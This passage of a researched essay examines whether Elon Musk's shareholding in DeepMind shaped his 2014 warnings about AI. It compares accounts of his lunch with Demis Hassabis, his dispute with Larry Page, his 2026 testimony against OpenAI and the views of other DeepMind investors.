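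Hassabis seems to have sought Musk out. Metz and colleagues write that the two met at a conference run by Thiel's investment fund, which had also put money into SpaceX, and that Hassabis got a tour of the rocket factory. Hassabis told Isaacson, "Elon and I hit it off right away." After the tour they had lunch in the canteen and talked about Mars.

Accounts differ on what Hassabis said next. In Isaacson's, Hassabis told Musk to add AI to his list of disasters that a Mars colony would let humanity survive, because machines might decide to dispose of people. In the version by Metz and colleagues, Hassabis said the colony would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Isaacson's version makes a colony more valuable by adding AI to the disasters that could strike the Earth, whereas the other implies that a colony gives no protection from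 AI if it can follow people there.

Mallaby told his version of the story at the launch of his book, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. In his telling, Musk says that he has the most important project in science, because people can go to Mars if anything goes wrong on Earth. Hassabis replies that he is working on AI, and that if his AI wants to follow Musk to Mars, "it'll just build its own rocket".

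Musk's remark to CNBC in June 2014 that AI would chase people to Mars fits this second argument. It is the best early support for the account by Metz and colleagues, because he made it more than nine years before they published. But the remark was well known by then and could have influenced how people remembered the lunch.

Maureen Dowd wrote in a 2017 Vanity Fair article that Musk wanted a settlement beyond Earth partly as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity, according to Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over*. Newser does not say when Musk held this view, so it may be what he thought in 2017. If he already held it when he met Hassabis, then Hassabis did not introduce him to the danger.

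Musk has continued to treat Mars as a refuge. In 2023 Isaacson heard him speculate about how long people had to build a colony there before an AI apocalypse, and Fortune (2026) reports that he told a court that SpaceX was "life insurance for life as we know it". If Hassabis did argue that Mars was no escape, he persuaded Musk that AI was dangerous but did not permanently change his mind about Mars.

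All three narrators say Musk then went quiet. In two accounts, the silence leads to worry. Isaacson says Musk paused for almost a minute while he took in the possibility, and Metz and colleagues say he was speechless and had not thought about that danger before. In Mallaby's account, the long silence leads to ambition, and Musk ends it by saying, "I think I want to do AI, too."

Musk probably thought hard about what Hassabis had said, but he does that with many things, so his silence is weak evidence of shock. Isaacson describes another long silence, on a patio in Austin in 2023, and says that Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, called this habit "batch processing".

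### How many witnesses?

The accounts place only Musk and Hassabis at the lunch, so each must come from one of them or from someone they told. Isaacson quotes Hassabis by name and also interviewed Musk at length about AI. His Time article is adapted from his biography of Musk, so the two count as one account. Metz and colleagues spoke to more than 80 people and quote Hassabis on his first meeting with Thiel, but they don't name a source for the lunch. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. At least two of the three accounts therefore probably rely heavily on Hassabis's memory.

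Musk has told the story in one legal document, *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), which opened his first lawsuit against OpenAI. He alleged that Hassabis had emphasised the dangers of AI during a conversation at the factory, and that Musk then became "increasingly concerned" that AI could surpass people and threaten humanity.

Musk's lawyers appear to have taken the complaint's account from Isaacson, which makes it less valuable than an independent recollection from Musk would be. The complaint contains the odd phrase "artificial intelligence-systems", with the same stray hyphen as Isaacson's Time article. It also puts the sentence containing that phrase in quotation marks, as if Musk had spoken it, though Isaacson wrote it as a summary of Musk's argument. Musk was evidently willing to endorse the account, which gives it some weight. But he was suing on the basis that he had helped to found OpenAI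 out of concern for humanity, and an early date for that concern helped his case.

| Account | Probable source | What it says about Mars and AI | What Musk does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newser, on Dowd (2017) | Musk | Mars is a bolt-hole if AI turns on people | Invests to keep a "wary eye" on DeepMind |
| Isaacson (2023) | Hassabis, perhaps also Musk | AI belongs on the list of threats | Pauses for almost a minute; invests to monitor DeepMind |
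| Metz and colleagues (2023) | Not named | Machines could follow people to Mars | Is speechless; invests to be closer to the technology |
| Musk's complaint (2024) | Isaacson's article, with Musk's approval | AI is dangerous; no mention of Mars | Becomes "increasingly concerned" |
| Council on Foreign Relations event with Mallaby (2026) | Probably Hassabis | AI could build a rocket and follow | Falls silent; wants to "do AI, too" |

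As a founder who needed investors, Hassabis also had a reason to make the danger vivid. He told Metz and colleagues that he spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, and planned to win his attention by talking about chess. Mallaby said at the launch that colleagues at Hassabis's earlier games company called him the Jedi, because he could look people in the eye and make them believe things. He may well have planned to raise the subject of Mars with Musk in the same way. The warning could still have been sincere, but because Musk was preoccupied with human extinction, telling him that DeepMind's technology could cause it also suggested that the company mattered more than his rockets.

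In both Isaacson's account and the one by Metz and colleagues, Hassabis argued to Musk that AI was dangerous before Musk owned any shares in DeepMind. Neither account describes Hassabis showing him a program. Metz and colleagues mention the Atari system only after Musk has invested, and they describe Larry Page, not Musk, watching it. Hassabis's argument was about machines that nobody had built, so it didn't depend on a result from DeepMind. Musk heard it over lunch because he and Hassabis had an investor in common.

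### What the shares let him see

Scarola's *Elon Musk Invested in an A.I. Company Just to Keep Tabs on It* quotes Musk as saying in the Vanity Fair interview that his stake in DeepMind gave him "more visibility into the rate at which things were improving". He added that the improvement was accelerating, "far faster than people realize".

Musk's legal rights as a small shareholder would not have let him see how fast DeepMind was progressing, so if he remembers correctly, someone at the company was keeping him informed. He had made much the same claim in the email that appeared on Edge in 2014, so he had held to it for more than two years.

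However, Musk used the past tense for what the shares gave him and the present tense for the acceleration, and by 2017 he had other ways to judge the field. In August 2015 he attended the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, at SpaceX. Later that year he co-founded OpenAI, whose researchers he could question, and in 2016 AlphaGo won a widely watched match. A person needs to compare at least two periods to see that progress is speeding up. Musk was a shareholder for about two years at most, and possibly for less than one, so he probably formed some of this judgement after his stake had ended.

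He also had a theory about why other people weren't worried. He told Vanity Fair that in everyday life "you don't see robots walking around", except perhaps a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Research does run ahead of products, and anyone who judged AI by what was in the shops in 2013 would have badly underestimated it. But researchers who read the Atari paper that December were judging AI by research rather than products. Musk compared himself with the general public, but assessing the access claim requires comparing him with well-informed outsiders.

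Reporters attributed more to Musk than he had said in the interview. AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* describes the stake as the "ammunition" that Musk needed to go out and warn people. That is the reporter's interpretation, as the words quoted from Musk are about visibility. Scarola calls Musk's motive for investing a revelation, although Musk had given it on CNBC in 2014. Scarola also writes that Musk expected "evil" to emerge in 5 to 10 years "from now", which is probably the Edge forecast counted from 2017 instead of 2014. Fortune relied on the CNBC remarks again that April when it wrote that worry had driven Musk to invest. The 2017 coverage therefore states his motive several times but draws on only two interviews.

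None of these accounts names a result, demonstration or document that Musk saw at DeepMind while he was a shareholder. The 2024 complaint describes DeepMind's technology at some length to explain why Musk was troubled by Google's lead, but its example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The complaint calls AlphaZero one of DeepMind's "initial developments", although the company announced it in December 2017, nearly four years after Musk's stake ended. The complaint's paragraphs about his meeting with Hassabis and the sale don't mention that he owned shares.

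The complaint includes one story about someone leaving a DeepMind meeting alarmed. According to Musk's lawyers, an investor remarked after meeting Hassabis that the best thing he could have done for the human race was to shoot Hassabis then and there. They present the remark as already reported, without naming the investor or giving a date. The investor was presumably joking, and may have been reacting to Hassabis's ambitions rather than to anything a program had done.

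Musk's private emails suggest another reason he expected AI to advance quickly. In February 2016, he told Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, in an email OpenAI later published, that he was surprised AI researchers were taking so long to figure out the concepts, which didn't "sound super hard" to him. He also thought the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year, though it might not pass 50% within two or three years. DeepMind had announced AlphaGo's first victory over a professional a few weeks earlier, so he had fresh public evidence of the company's progress. But if he thought the remaining problems sounded easy, he would have expected AGI soon regardless of what he had seen inside a laboratory.

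### Persuaded, watching or alarmed

Most retellings combine the claims that Hassabis persuaded Musk that AI was dangerous, that Musk invested to keep watch, and that what he then saw alarmed him. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

Fairly good evidence suggests that Hassabis persuaded Musk, or at least began to. Hassabis describes their conversation over lunch, Musk accepted the description in court papers, and Musk's behaviour seems to have changed afterwards. Isaacson writes that within weeks Musk was telling Page about DeepMind, and that he came to raise the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" when the two talked at night. The lunch itself may have had only a modest effect, since Isaacson writes that Musk decided only that Hassabis "might be right".

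Musk could also have come across the idea earlier. In his complaint, he compares his concerns with those of Hawking and of Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy's essay on why the future might not need people came out in 2000, twelve years before the lunch. The complaint doesn't say whether or when Musk read it, but he could easily have found it through his interest in human extinction. Hassabis may have made him take seriously a danger he had already heard of and set aside.

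The claim that Musk invested to keep watch has the best support. He said so on television in 2014, before anyone had much reason to ask, and he hasn't changed his explanation since. Metz and colleagues report that he broke an informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run. That would suggest an unusual motive, but he had also invested in the payments company Stripe by 2011, so he can't have followed the rule very strictly. His 3% stake also fits the claim, because it was large enough to give him access to DeepMind's founder but too small to give him control of the company.

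Mallaby instead attributes Musk's interest in DeepMind to ambition. He describes Musk as having a "will to win" and wanting to be the dominant industrialist of the century, and has him go straight from the silence in the canteen to trying to buy DeepMind. This omits Musk's purchase of DeepMind shares and the gap of at least a year between the two events. Someone who wanted to own the leading AI company might buy a small stake first, so ambition can't be ruled out. But by Isaacson's account, Musk tried to buy DeepMind only after he learned that Google was about to. Curiosity mixed with worry explains the share purchase better than ambition does, though ambition may explain more of what he did at the end of 2013.

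The evidence that Musk was alarmed by things he saw while a shareholder is much thinner. It consists of two statements by Musk himself, both about speed. Isaacson interviewed Musk at length, and Mallaby did the same with Hassabis, but neither Isaacson's article nor Mallaby's talk describes Musk watching a program learn between the lunch and the fight over the sale. Any biographer would have wanted to include such a scene, so its absence makes a single dramatic demonstration unlikely, though it doesn't prove that none took place.

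The narrower claim that DeepMind changed Musk's view of how soon the danger would arrive is easier to believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the lunch Musk saw a 10% chance that someone would build a superintelligence within twenty years, and a 20% chance that it would destroy humanity if built. He would then have put the risk over those twenty years at 2%. If a year of good news from Hassabis raised the 10% to 40%, his estimate of the risk would have risen to 8%, even though he had learned nothing new about why such a machine would be dangerous. The best evidence that something like this happened would be any updates Hassabis sent Musk in 2013, along with Musk's replies.

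## Court testimony and the dispute over Google's ownership

Musk reacted more strongly to Google's purchase of DeepMind than to anything DeepMind is known to have shown him, so he may have feared the new owner more than the research. The evidence comes from journalists' accounts of his arguments with Larry Page and from his testimony about those arguments at the 2026 jury trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI.

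### The attempt to stop the sale

Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind. Isaacson writes that Musk and Luke Nosek tried to arrange financing to stop the deal and, during a party in Los Angeles, spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis. On the call, Musk told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI.

Nosek sat on DeepMind's board, and his firm, Founders Fund, held 27.4% of the shares. Musk's 3.1% brought their combined stake to 30.5%, almost exactly as much as the three founders held together. But at Google's price of $650 million, the fund stood to receive about $178 million, and it had invested other people's money, so Nosek could not easily have asked it to refuse. A rival bidder would have needed to offer about as much as Google. Google was paying mainly for DeepMind's researchers, who could leave if they disliked a new owner.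 That made Hassabis the person to persuade, but he still sold to Google.

In Isaacson's account of the call, Musk objects to Google as the buyer. He doesn't mention anything DeepMind had built or ask Hassabis to slow down. Someone frightened by a research result might also have wanted to buy the company, since an owner can order a slowdown, but he would probably have mentioned the result.

### What Page believed

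Page dismissed Musk's warnings about AI in their late-night talks. Their best-known argument took place at one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley. Musk said that without safeguards AI might make people irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence and even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light, which Page thought sentimental.

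Metz and colleagues describe Page's position slightly differently. They write that he expected people to merge with machines eventually, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. Both accounts end with Page calling Musk a "specieist" (the spelling varies), someone who favours his own species over digital life.

Page's argument has two weak points. First, it depends on the machines being conscious, and nobody knew how to check that. A machine could outperform people at everything and feel nothing, and replacing people with it would then destroy the consciousness Page said was valuable. Second, even if a conscious machine matters as much as a person, it doesn't follow that people may be sacrificed to make room for it, so Musk could have accepted Page's view of machine minds and still objected to human extinction.

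The disagreement gave Musk a reason to worry about Page in particular. Safety precautions take time and money, and an owner who wouldn't much mind if machines replaced people has less reason to pay for them. Musk could therefore have considered DeepMind's programs harmless so far and still thought it dangerous for Page to own them.

### Was the party in 2013 or 2015?

The quarrel can help explain Musk's warnings of 2014 only if it happened in 2013, as Isaacson writes, and not in July 2015, as Metz and colleagues write.

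The later date, 2015, has better support. Metz and colleagues interviewed two guests from the party, and their article gives specific details, such as the three days of festivities Musk's wife had organised and the fire pit where some of the 30 or so guests gathered to listen. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, also puts the exchange in 2015, though it is unclear whether Musk gave the year in court or the reporter supplied it. Page could have used the same insult at two birthday parties in the same valley, but Isaacson more likely got the year wrong.

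DeepMind's ethics board met only once, at SpaceX, with Musk, Page and Hassabis present, and Musk concluded that it was worthless. Isaacson describes this meeting before Musk's May 2015 talk with President Obama, but Metz and colleagues date it to 14 August that year, which is another sign that Isaacson's chronology is loose.

Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" but an email from the trial shows that the plan for what became OpenAI was under way before the July 2015 party. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, sent Musk a five-point plan for an AI lab in June 2015, and Musk replied, "Agree on all," according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). An index of the exhibits on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, gives the date as 24 June. Either Page had used the word earlier, or Musk has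 condensed a long disagreement into a single scene. The second seems more likely, since Metz and colleagues quote him calling the insult "the last straw", which implies that there had been others.

Even if the party was in 2015, Musk's distrust of Page could have begun early enough to influence the warnings. The late-night talks and the Skype call would show that he already distrusted Page by then, but both accounts come from Isaacson, who wrote about ten years later and relied on the participants' memories.

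Page was still friendly enough with Musk to attend his party in 2015. Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again only after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google for OpenAI, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). So they were still friends throughout 2014, and wanting to protect that friendship may be why Musk didn't name Page or Google when he warned about AI.

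### A machine that obeys the wrong person

Musk has expressed two fears about AI that are easy to confuse. One is that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, and the other is that its owner will control it and gain enormous power. If nobody can control it, it makes little difference who owns it, except that a careless owner might build it sooner or with fewer precautions.

Musk's 2014 warnings were almost all about a machine that nobody could control. In his story about summoning a demon, the summoner cannot control it, whoever he is. In October, Musk proposed government oversight, which would bind every developer, and did not call for Google to give up DeepMind. In the email that appeared on Edge in November, he credited the leading AI companies with taking great steps to ensure safety. That praise is hard to reconcile with his later description of Page to the jury, unless he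 meant DeepMind's founders and not Page, who ran Google.

This counts against Google's purchase as the main cause of the warnings. If the purchase had been the main cause, Musk should have said something that year about one company holding too much power. His friendship with Page could explain why he left out names, but he could have warned about concentrated power without naming anyone.

### What the jury heard

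Musk's suit accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others of betraying the organisation's non-profit mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and ended on 18 May, when the jury found that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

Musk told the jury that he saw the need for a non-profit AI lab after talking to Page, who did not seem alarmed enough about the risks. Google was then leading the field with DeepMind, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). Musk testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived, Dawn reports. Musk also complained that Google had all the money, computers and talent, according to the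 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Courthouse News reports that he spoke mostly in a monotone and became most animated when he talked about Page.

This testimony is good evidence about why Musk says he founded OpenAI in 2015, but much weaker evidence about 2014, because he was explaining a later decision. In these reports, he does not describe any program, result or document that he saw while he owned DeepMind shares.

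### "Since college"

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Musk had worried since college about what could happen when computers become smarter than people, according to Michigan Public. "As AI became more advanced, Elon became more worried," Molo added.

If Molo was right, Musk's worry began in the 1990s, before DeepMind existed, so neither Hassabis nor the shares could have started it. But Molo said this in his opening statement, which is not evidence. It is also hard to reconcile with the complaint in Musk's first suit against OpenAI, which dates his increasing concern from the 2012 conversation with Hassabis. Musk's two legal teams chose starting dates at least 15 years apart, and both had a reason to show that he was worried early and for unselfish reasons.

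Musk's remark in the Edge email that he had "never raised this issue until recent months" doesn't contradict Molo, since Musk could have worried privately for years before warning the public. But it seems to contradict Isaacson, who says Musk repeatedly raised the subject with Page from 2012. Either Musk meant that he hadn't raised it publicly, or he had forgotten, or Isaacson's account exaggerates.

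If Musk's worry about AI began in college, DeepMind did not start it, but the company could still have made it urgent. Molo's remark that Musk became more worried as AI advanced is consistent with that possibility, though it does not mention DeepMind.

### What an oath adds

Sworn testimony has some advantages over an interview. Lying under oath is a crime, the other side's lawyer can challenge the witness, and both sides can demand documents. For example, Musk posted in 2023 that he had given OpenAI about $100 million. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed him in court until he conceded that the figure was $38 million.

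His story about Page did not get the same test. News reports of the trial do not name Page or Hassabis among the witnesses, so the jury heard only Musk's side of the conversation. Savitt did question Musk's similar claim that he had met Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. He asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the meeting was about AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. Isaacson had described the meeting in 2023 but quoted only Musk.

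"This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), and she told both sides not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity. Savitt therefore had little opportunity or need to ask when Musk had first feared extinction or what had changed his mind.

The documents also start too late to cover what Hassabis, Nosek and Musk wrote to one another in 2012 and 2013. The Verge describes emails from as early as 2015. The incomplete Hugging Face index includes a July 2014 agreement setting up Musk's charitable fund, but its earliest email is Altman's plan of June 2015. The lawyers were arguing about promises made at OpenAI, so they had no reason to ask for the earlier correspondence.

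### "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

The later emails show how Musk thought about DeepMind once he no longer owned any of it. Brockman testified that Musk talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and was "very consistent and fixated" on him. At a dinner about AI with Musk and Altman, the first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking was, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" This comes from *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, Digitpatrox's repost of a Verge article. Brockman was a defendant and had reasons to make Musk look obsessed, but Musk's emails support his testimony.

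| Date | Writer | What the email says | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Musk | Suggests the name "Freemind", the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" | Concentrated power |
| 2016 | Musk | A dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding was "extremely alarming" | DeepMind's lead |
| December 2016 | Musk | "Deepmind is moving very fast" | DeepMind's lead |
| September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever, to Musk | Musk fears that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship" | Concentrated power |
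| January 2018 | Musk | OpenAI is heading for "certain failure relative to Google" | DeepMind's lead |
| Late 2018 | Musk | "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis" | Concentrated power |

By 2017 Musk was worried about an AGI that would obey Hassabis and make him a dictator. Four years earlier, he had tried to keep Hassabis from coming under Page's control. Musk seems to have moved to this worry from an earlier fear between late 2014 and late 2015, around the time he decided to build a competitor.

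The "extremely alarming" dinner is the strongest support for the access claim in the trial documents. Musk wrote in a private email, years before he sued anyone, that a conversation with DeepMind's founder had left him more frightened than before. He compared DeepMind to a team playing in the Super Bowl while OpenAI played in the Puppy Bowl, a television programme in which puppies play with toys, so he was apparently alarmed by how far ahead DeepMind was. But the dinner could have taken place at any time before December 2015, and if it was in 2015, it came after the warnings. Musk also did not need shares in DeepMind to attend.

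Hassabis was still writing to Musk in January 2016, when he objected to OpenAI's plan to publish its work openly, which he called "actually very dangerous". Musk could therefore have kept learning about DeepMind from Hassabis after the sale, which makes his claim of "direct exposure" in November 2014 more believable than the date his shareholding ended would suggest. By 2018 some of what reached him was gossip, including a rumour from Shivon Zilis, then on OpenAI's board, about people who met in a London coffee shop without their phones so that they could talk away from Hassabis.

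### Did he worry only when others were in charge?

According to Axios, Savitt's questions implied that Musk became more concerned about safety whenever someone else was in control. If this were true of DeepMind, losing access to the company would have prompted his warnings. Musk had a stake in DeepMind and a friend on its board until January 2014. Five months later, he talked about *The Terminator* on CNBC.

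There is plenty of evidence that Musk wanted control of OpenAI. In 2017 its founders discussed turning it into a for-profit company, and one proposed division of the shares would have given him 51.2%. He also wanted the right to appoint four directors. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that he had shown them that absolute control was "extremely important" to him. Altman testified that Musk wanted that control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In December 2016 Musk had regretted making OpenAI a non-profit because he thought it lacked urgency. That complaint is hard to reconcile with caution being his main concern, unless he thought a DeepMind victory was the greater danger.

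Musk replied that initial control was "standard practice" and that he would have lost it as other investors joined. When Savitt asked whether the profit motive also made Musk's own company, xAI, less safe, he agreed that it was a general problem, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Savitt also asked whether Musk had ever posted on Twitter about regulating AI, and he couldn't remember. Musk had called for regulatory oversight in a speech at MIT in October 2014, more than a year before OpenAI existed.

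Some of his private emails also count against Savitt's theory. In November 2015 he told Altman that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", then "action should follow belief", even if it meant less time for SpaceX and Tesla. The following April, when he was OpenAI's main backer, he wrote to the head of the chip company Nvidia that he hoped the lab was "not paving the road to hell with good intentions", so he could worry even about a project he was funding. By Isaacson's account, he was also pressing Page about the danger in 2012 and 2013, before he had lost anything.

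Savitt's theory is hard to test further because it predicts that Musk would relax if he were in charge of the leading AI company, and he has never been in that position. Google led when he gave his warnings in 2014, and at the trial he said that xAI would probably not be the first to reach AGI.

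## Investors with similar access who gave no such warning

Several of DeepMind's other backers could learn at least as much about the company as Musk could. If its research was alarming in itself, we would expect some of them to have warned the public too. The best known, Peter Thiel, did call AI dangerous in these years, but he thought it was a long way off.

### Who else could see inside

Two days after Google confirmed the purchase, Daily Research News' *Google Buys AI Start-Up DeepMind* (2014) listed Tallinn, Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures as investors. Horizons invests the private money of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. The entrepreneur Scott Banister had also invested, and Geoffrey Hinton held a few shares.

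Founders Fund had the best access of these investors. It was the largest shareholder, and its partner Luke Nosek sat on the board for almost three years, ten months longer than Tallinn. Thiel was never a director, so he would have had to hear about the research from Nosek or Hassabis. David Gammon, a director for ten months in 2011, left before DeepMind had produced much.

Horizons probably got a board seat in 2013. Bdaily (2016) describes Bart Swanson as an adviser to Horizons. He became a director on 11 June 2013, three days before one of the share issues Companies House lists for that year. Tallinn had also joined the board within days of a share issue.

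DeepMind wanted $65 million in its series C round, with Founders Fund as the lead investor, but Nosek telephoned to say that his partners no longer wanted to lead. Solina Chau, the founder of Horizons, then put in $13.6 million, Founders Fund put in $9.2 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million. These sums come from tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of Mallaby's book, and may not be exact. They leave little more than $2 million for everyone else, which is less than Musk's $5 million and weakens the case that he bought his shares in 2013.

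None of Nosek, Chau, Swanson, Gammon and Banister became known for warning about AI between 2012 and 2015. Some of them may have given warnings on panels or in interviews with small publications, and only a thorough search of those could establish that all five were silent.

### Thiel thought it was dangerous but distant

Thiel knew the argument for fearing AI before DeepMind existed. A 2012 LessWrong post, *Peter Thiel's AGI discussion in his startups class*, describes him as a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, perhaps its main donor, and as an investor in Vicarious.

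Thiel taught the class, a course on start-ups, at Stanford that year. According to a student's notes, he said that AI would give people more and more control over the world until it became superhuman, and then they would lose control altogether. He thought most technologies had no such sudden reversal. He also asked his guests, who worked at AI companies, how dangerous the technology was. Scott Brown, a co-founder of Vicarious, replied that his company should treat its work with the same reverence as bombs or super-viruses, but that he expected things to turn out well.

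Thiel was talking publicly about losing control of AI two years before Musk was, while his fund owned a large part of DeepMind. He didn't present the risk as an emergency. In the same session he argued that AI was a promising field for a start-up, partly because nobody regulated it and partly because few people were working on it.

That second reason helps explain why Thiel lost interest in DeepMind. *Book review* reports that by late 2012 he found the company too expensive and too mainstream, and calls the latter complaint "bizarre" for that date. But Thiel liked AI because it was unfashionable, and by then Google and others were bidding for AI researchers, so he could reasonably have decided that the field was no longer neglected.

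tianpan.co gives a different reason, that the partners at Founders Fund doubted a company with no product and no plan for revenue. Both could be true. In neither account does the fund pull back because the research frightened anyone.

The refusal is some evidence that the fund had not seen progress at DeepMind by late 2012 that suggested AGI was close. If it had, a fund with a partner on the board should have wanted more shares at almost any price. However, the decision came before the Atari results were public, and possibly before they were good. It also came from Nosek's partners. Nosek, who had read the board papers, may have thought more highly of DeepMind than they did, since he later worked with Musk to try to keep Google from buying it.

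Thiel's remarks two years later are better evidence, because by then the fund had held its board seat through all of the Atari work. In December 2014 he gave a talk at Boston University about his book *Zero to One*, which the university described in *PayPal Cofounder Shares Entrepreneurial Wisdom*. Someone asked if he was as afraid of AI as Musk was, and the LessWrong post *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* transcribes his answer.

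He compared the arrival of AGI to aliens landing on Earth. He said people would first ask whether the aliens were friendly, not what they meant for the economy. He thought AI was probably the one worrying area of technology, since in his view nobody had "a clue as to how to make it friendly". But he worried about it less because he thought it was "unlikely to happen any time soon".

Yudkowsky used "friendly" to describe an AI whose goals are safe for people. Thiel's view of the danger was close to Musk's, but they differed on when it would arrive. A few weeks earlier, Musk had put serious danger five to ten years away. *Back to the Future* (2015), the abstract from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society for a lecture Thiel gave in March 2015, lists AI replacing humanity among "very long term nightmares" and contrasts these with the next twenty years, which it treats as the period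 worth planning for.

This is a problem for the access claim, because inside knowledge should have helped investors predict when AGI would arrive. A commenter on the transcript guessed that Musk's short forecast came from talking to Hassabis, but Thiel, who could also talk to Hassabis and had a partner on the board, expected a long wait. DeepMind's founders also expected AGI later than Musk did, so his short forecast probably came more from his own thinking than from the company.

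Thiel had his own reasons to expect slow progress. He had argued for years that technology was stagnating, and in the Harvard lecture he asked whether society would create enough of it. His fund had also just turned down the chance to lead DeepMind's round, and concluding soon afterwards that the company was close to AGI would have been uncomfortable. He may have leaned towards late dates for AGI as much as Musk leaned towards early ones, so the two could have heard the same news from London and come to different conclusions.

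### The other investors in Vicarious

In March 2014 Musk invested in Vicarious, which he discussed on CNBC that June. Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher joined the same round. All three presumably had similar access to the company, but only Musk became known for warning about AI.

Kutcher is a weak comparison because he had no known involvement in the debate. Zuckerberg is a more useful one because he had much better information about AI than an ordinary investor. Facebook had its own AI laboratory under Yann LeCun and had tried to buy DeepMind. In November 2014, Zuckerberg hosted the dinner at which his researchers tried to talk Musk out of his fears about AI.

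Zuckerberg made the disagreement public in July 2017, when he called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" in a live video, as Metz reports. He said he was really optimistic about AI and didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios". He thought panic could delay self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that "his understanding of the subject is limited". Hassabis told Metz that he found both men's views extreme.

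Zuckerberg may have been calm because he didn't think AI was special. While Facebook was bidding for DeepMind, Hassabis had dinner at Zuckerberg's house and, according to tianpan.co, deliberately moved the conversation from AI to virtual reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was equally enthusiastic about all of them. Someone who sees AI as one good product among several can welcome its rapid progress without fear, unless he also believes that it leads to machines more capable than people.

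Musk had already shown his fear of AI before the Vicarious round in March 2014, so the round can't explain it. But it shows that two rich, well-informed investors could back the same AI company in the same month and disagree completely about the danger.

### What the comparison shows

| Investor | Access | Heard the risk argument before investing? | Public position by January 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
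| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind director for two years | Yes, from 2007 | Warned from August 2011 |
| Elon Musk | DeepMind shareholder in touch with Hassabis; Vicarious investor | Yes, from Hassabis if not earlier | Warned from June 2014 |
| Peter Thiel | His fund was DeepMind's largest shareholder and had a board seat; Vicarious investor | Yes, he funded Yudkowsky's institute | Called AI worrying but distant |
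| Luke Nosek | DeepMind director for almost three years | Probably, through Thiel | No well-known warning |
| Bart Swanson, Horizons adviser | DeepMind director for seven months | Not known | No well-known warning |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Small DeepMind shareholder | Not known | No well-known warning |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Vicarious investor with his own AI laboratory | Not known | Argued against Musk in private |
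| Ashton Kutcher | Vicarious investor | Not known | No well-known warning |

Access to DeepMind is a poor predictor of which investors warned about AI. Nosek was on the board longer than Tallinn, and Musk, who warned most loudly, was never on it. Knowing the argument for AI risk before investing is a better predictor. The three investors who certainly knew it by then are also the three who called AI dangerous in public, although Thiel did so without urgency.

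With only eight investors, however, this pattern could easily be luck. Only Tallinn and Musk count here as having warned. If two of the eight were picked at random, the chance that both would be among the three who knew the argument is 3/8 × 2/7, or about 11%. If Nosek knew it too, the chance rises to 4/8 × 3/7, or about 21%.

The third column is also biased. We know what Tallinn was reading in 2007 because interviewers wanted to know why he was worried, but nobody has had much reason to ask Swanson what he was reading. If anyone had asked, some entries marked "not known" might be "yes", which would weaken the apparent link between the argument and the warnings.

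The investors who gave no warning show that access wasn't enough by itself to produce one. But even a perfect table of investors couldn't rule out that access contributed to a warning from someone who already accepted the argument about AI risk. Thiel is the only good test of that possibility, since he accepted the argument and had a partner on the board. He counts against it, but he is one man and got his information second-hand.

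### Were the others worried in private?

An investor who gave no public warning may still have been worried. Nosek is the most likely example, because he helped Musk try to stop the sale. He may have shared Musk's fear of AI or distrust of Page, or he may have thought DeepMind was worth more than Google was paying. If he was as frightened as Musk, then two of DeepMind's three longest-serving outside directors were alarmed, which would change the comparison considerably. The best evidence of his motives would be his letters and messages from late 2013.

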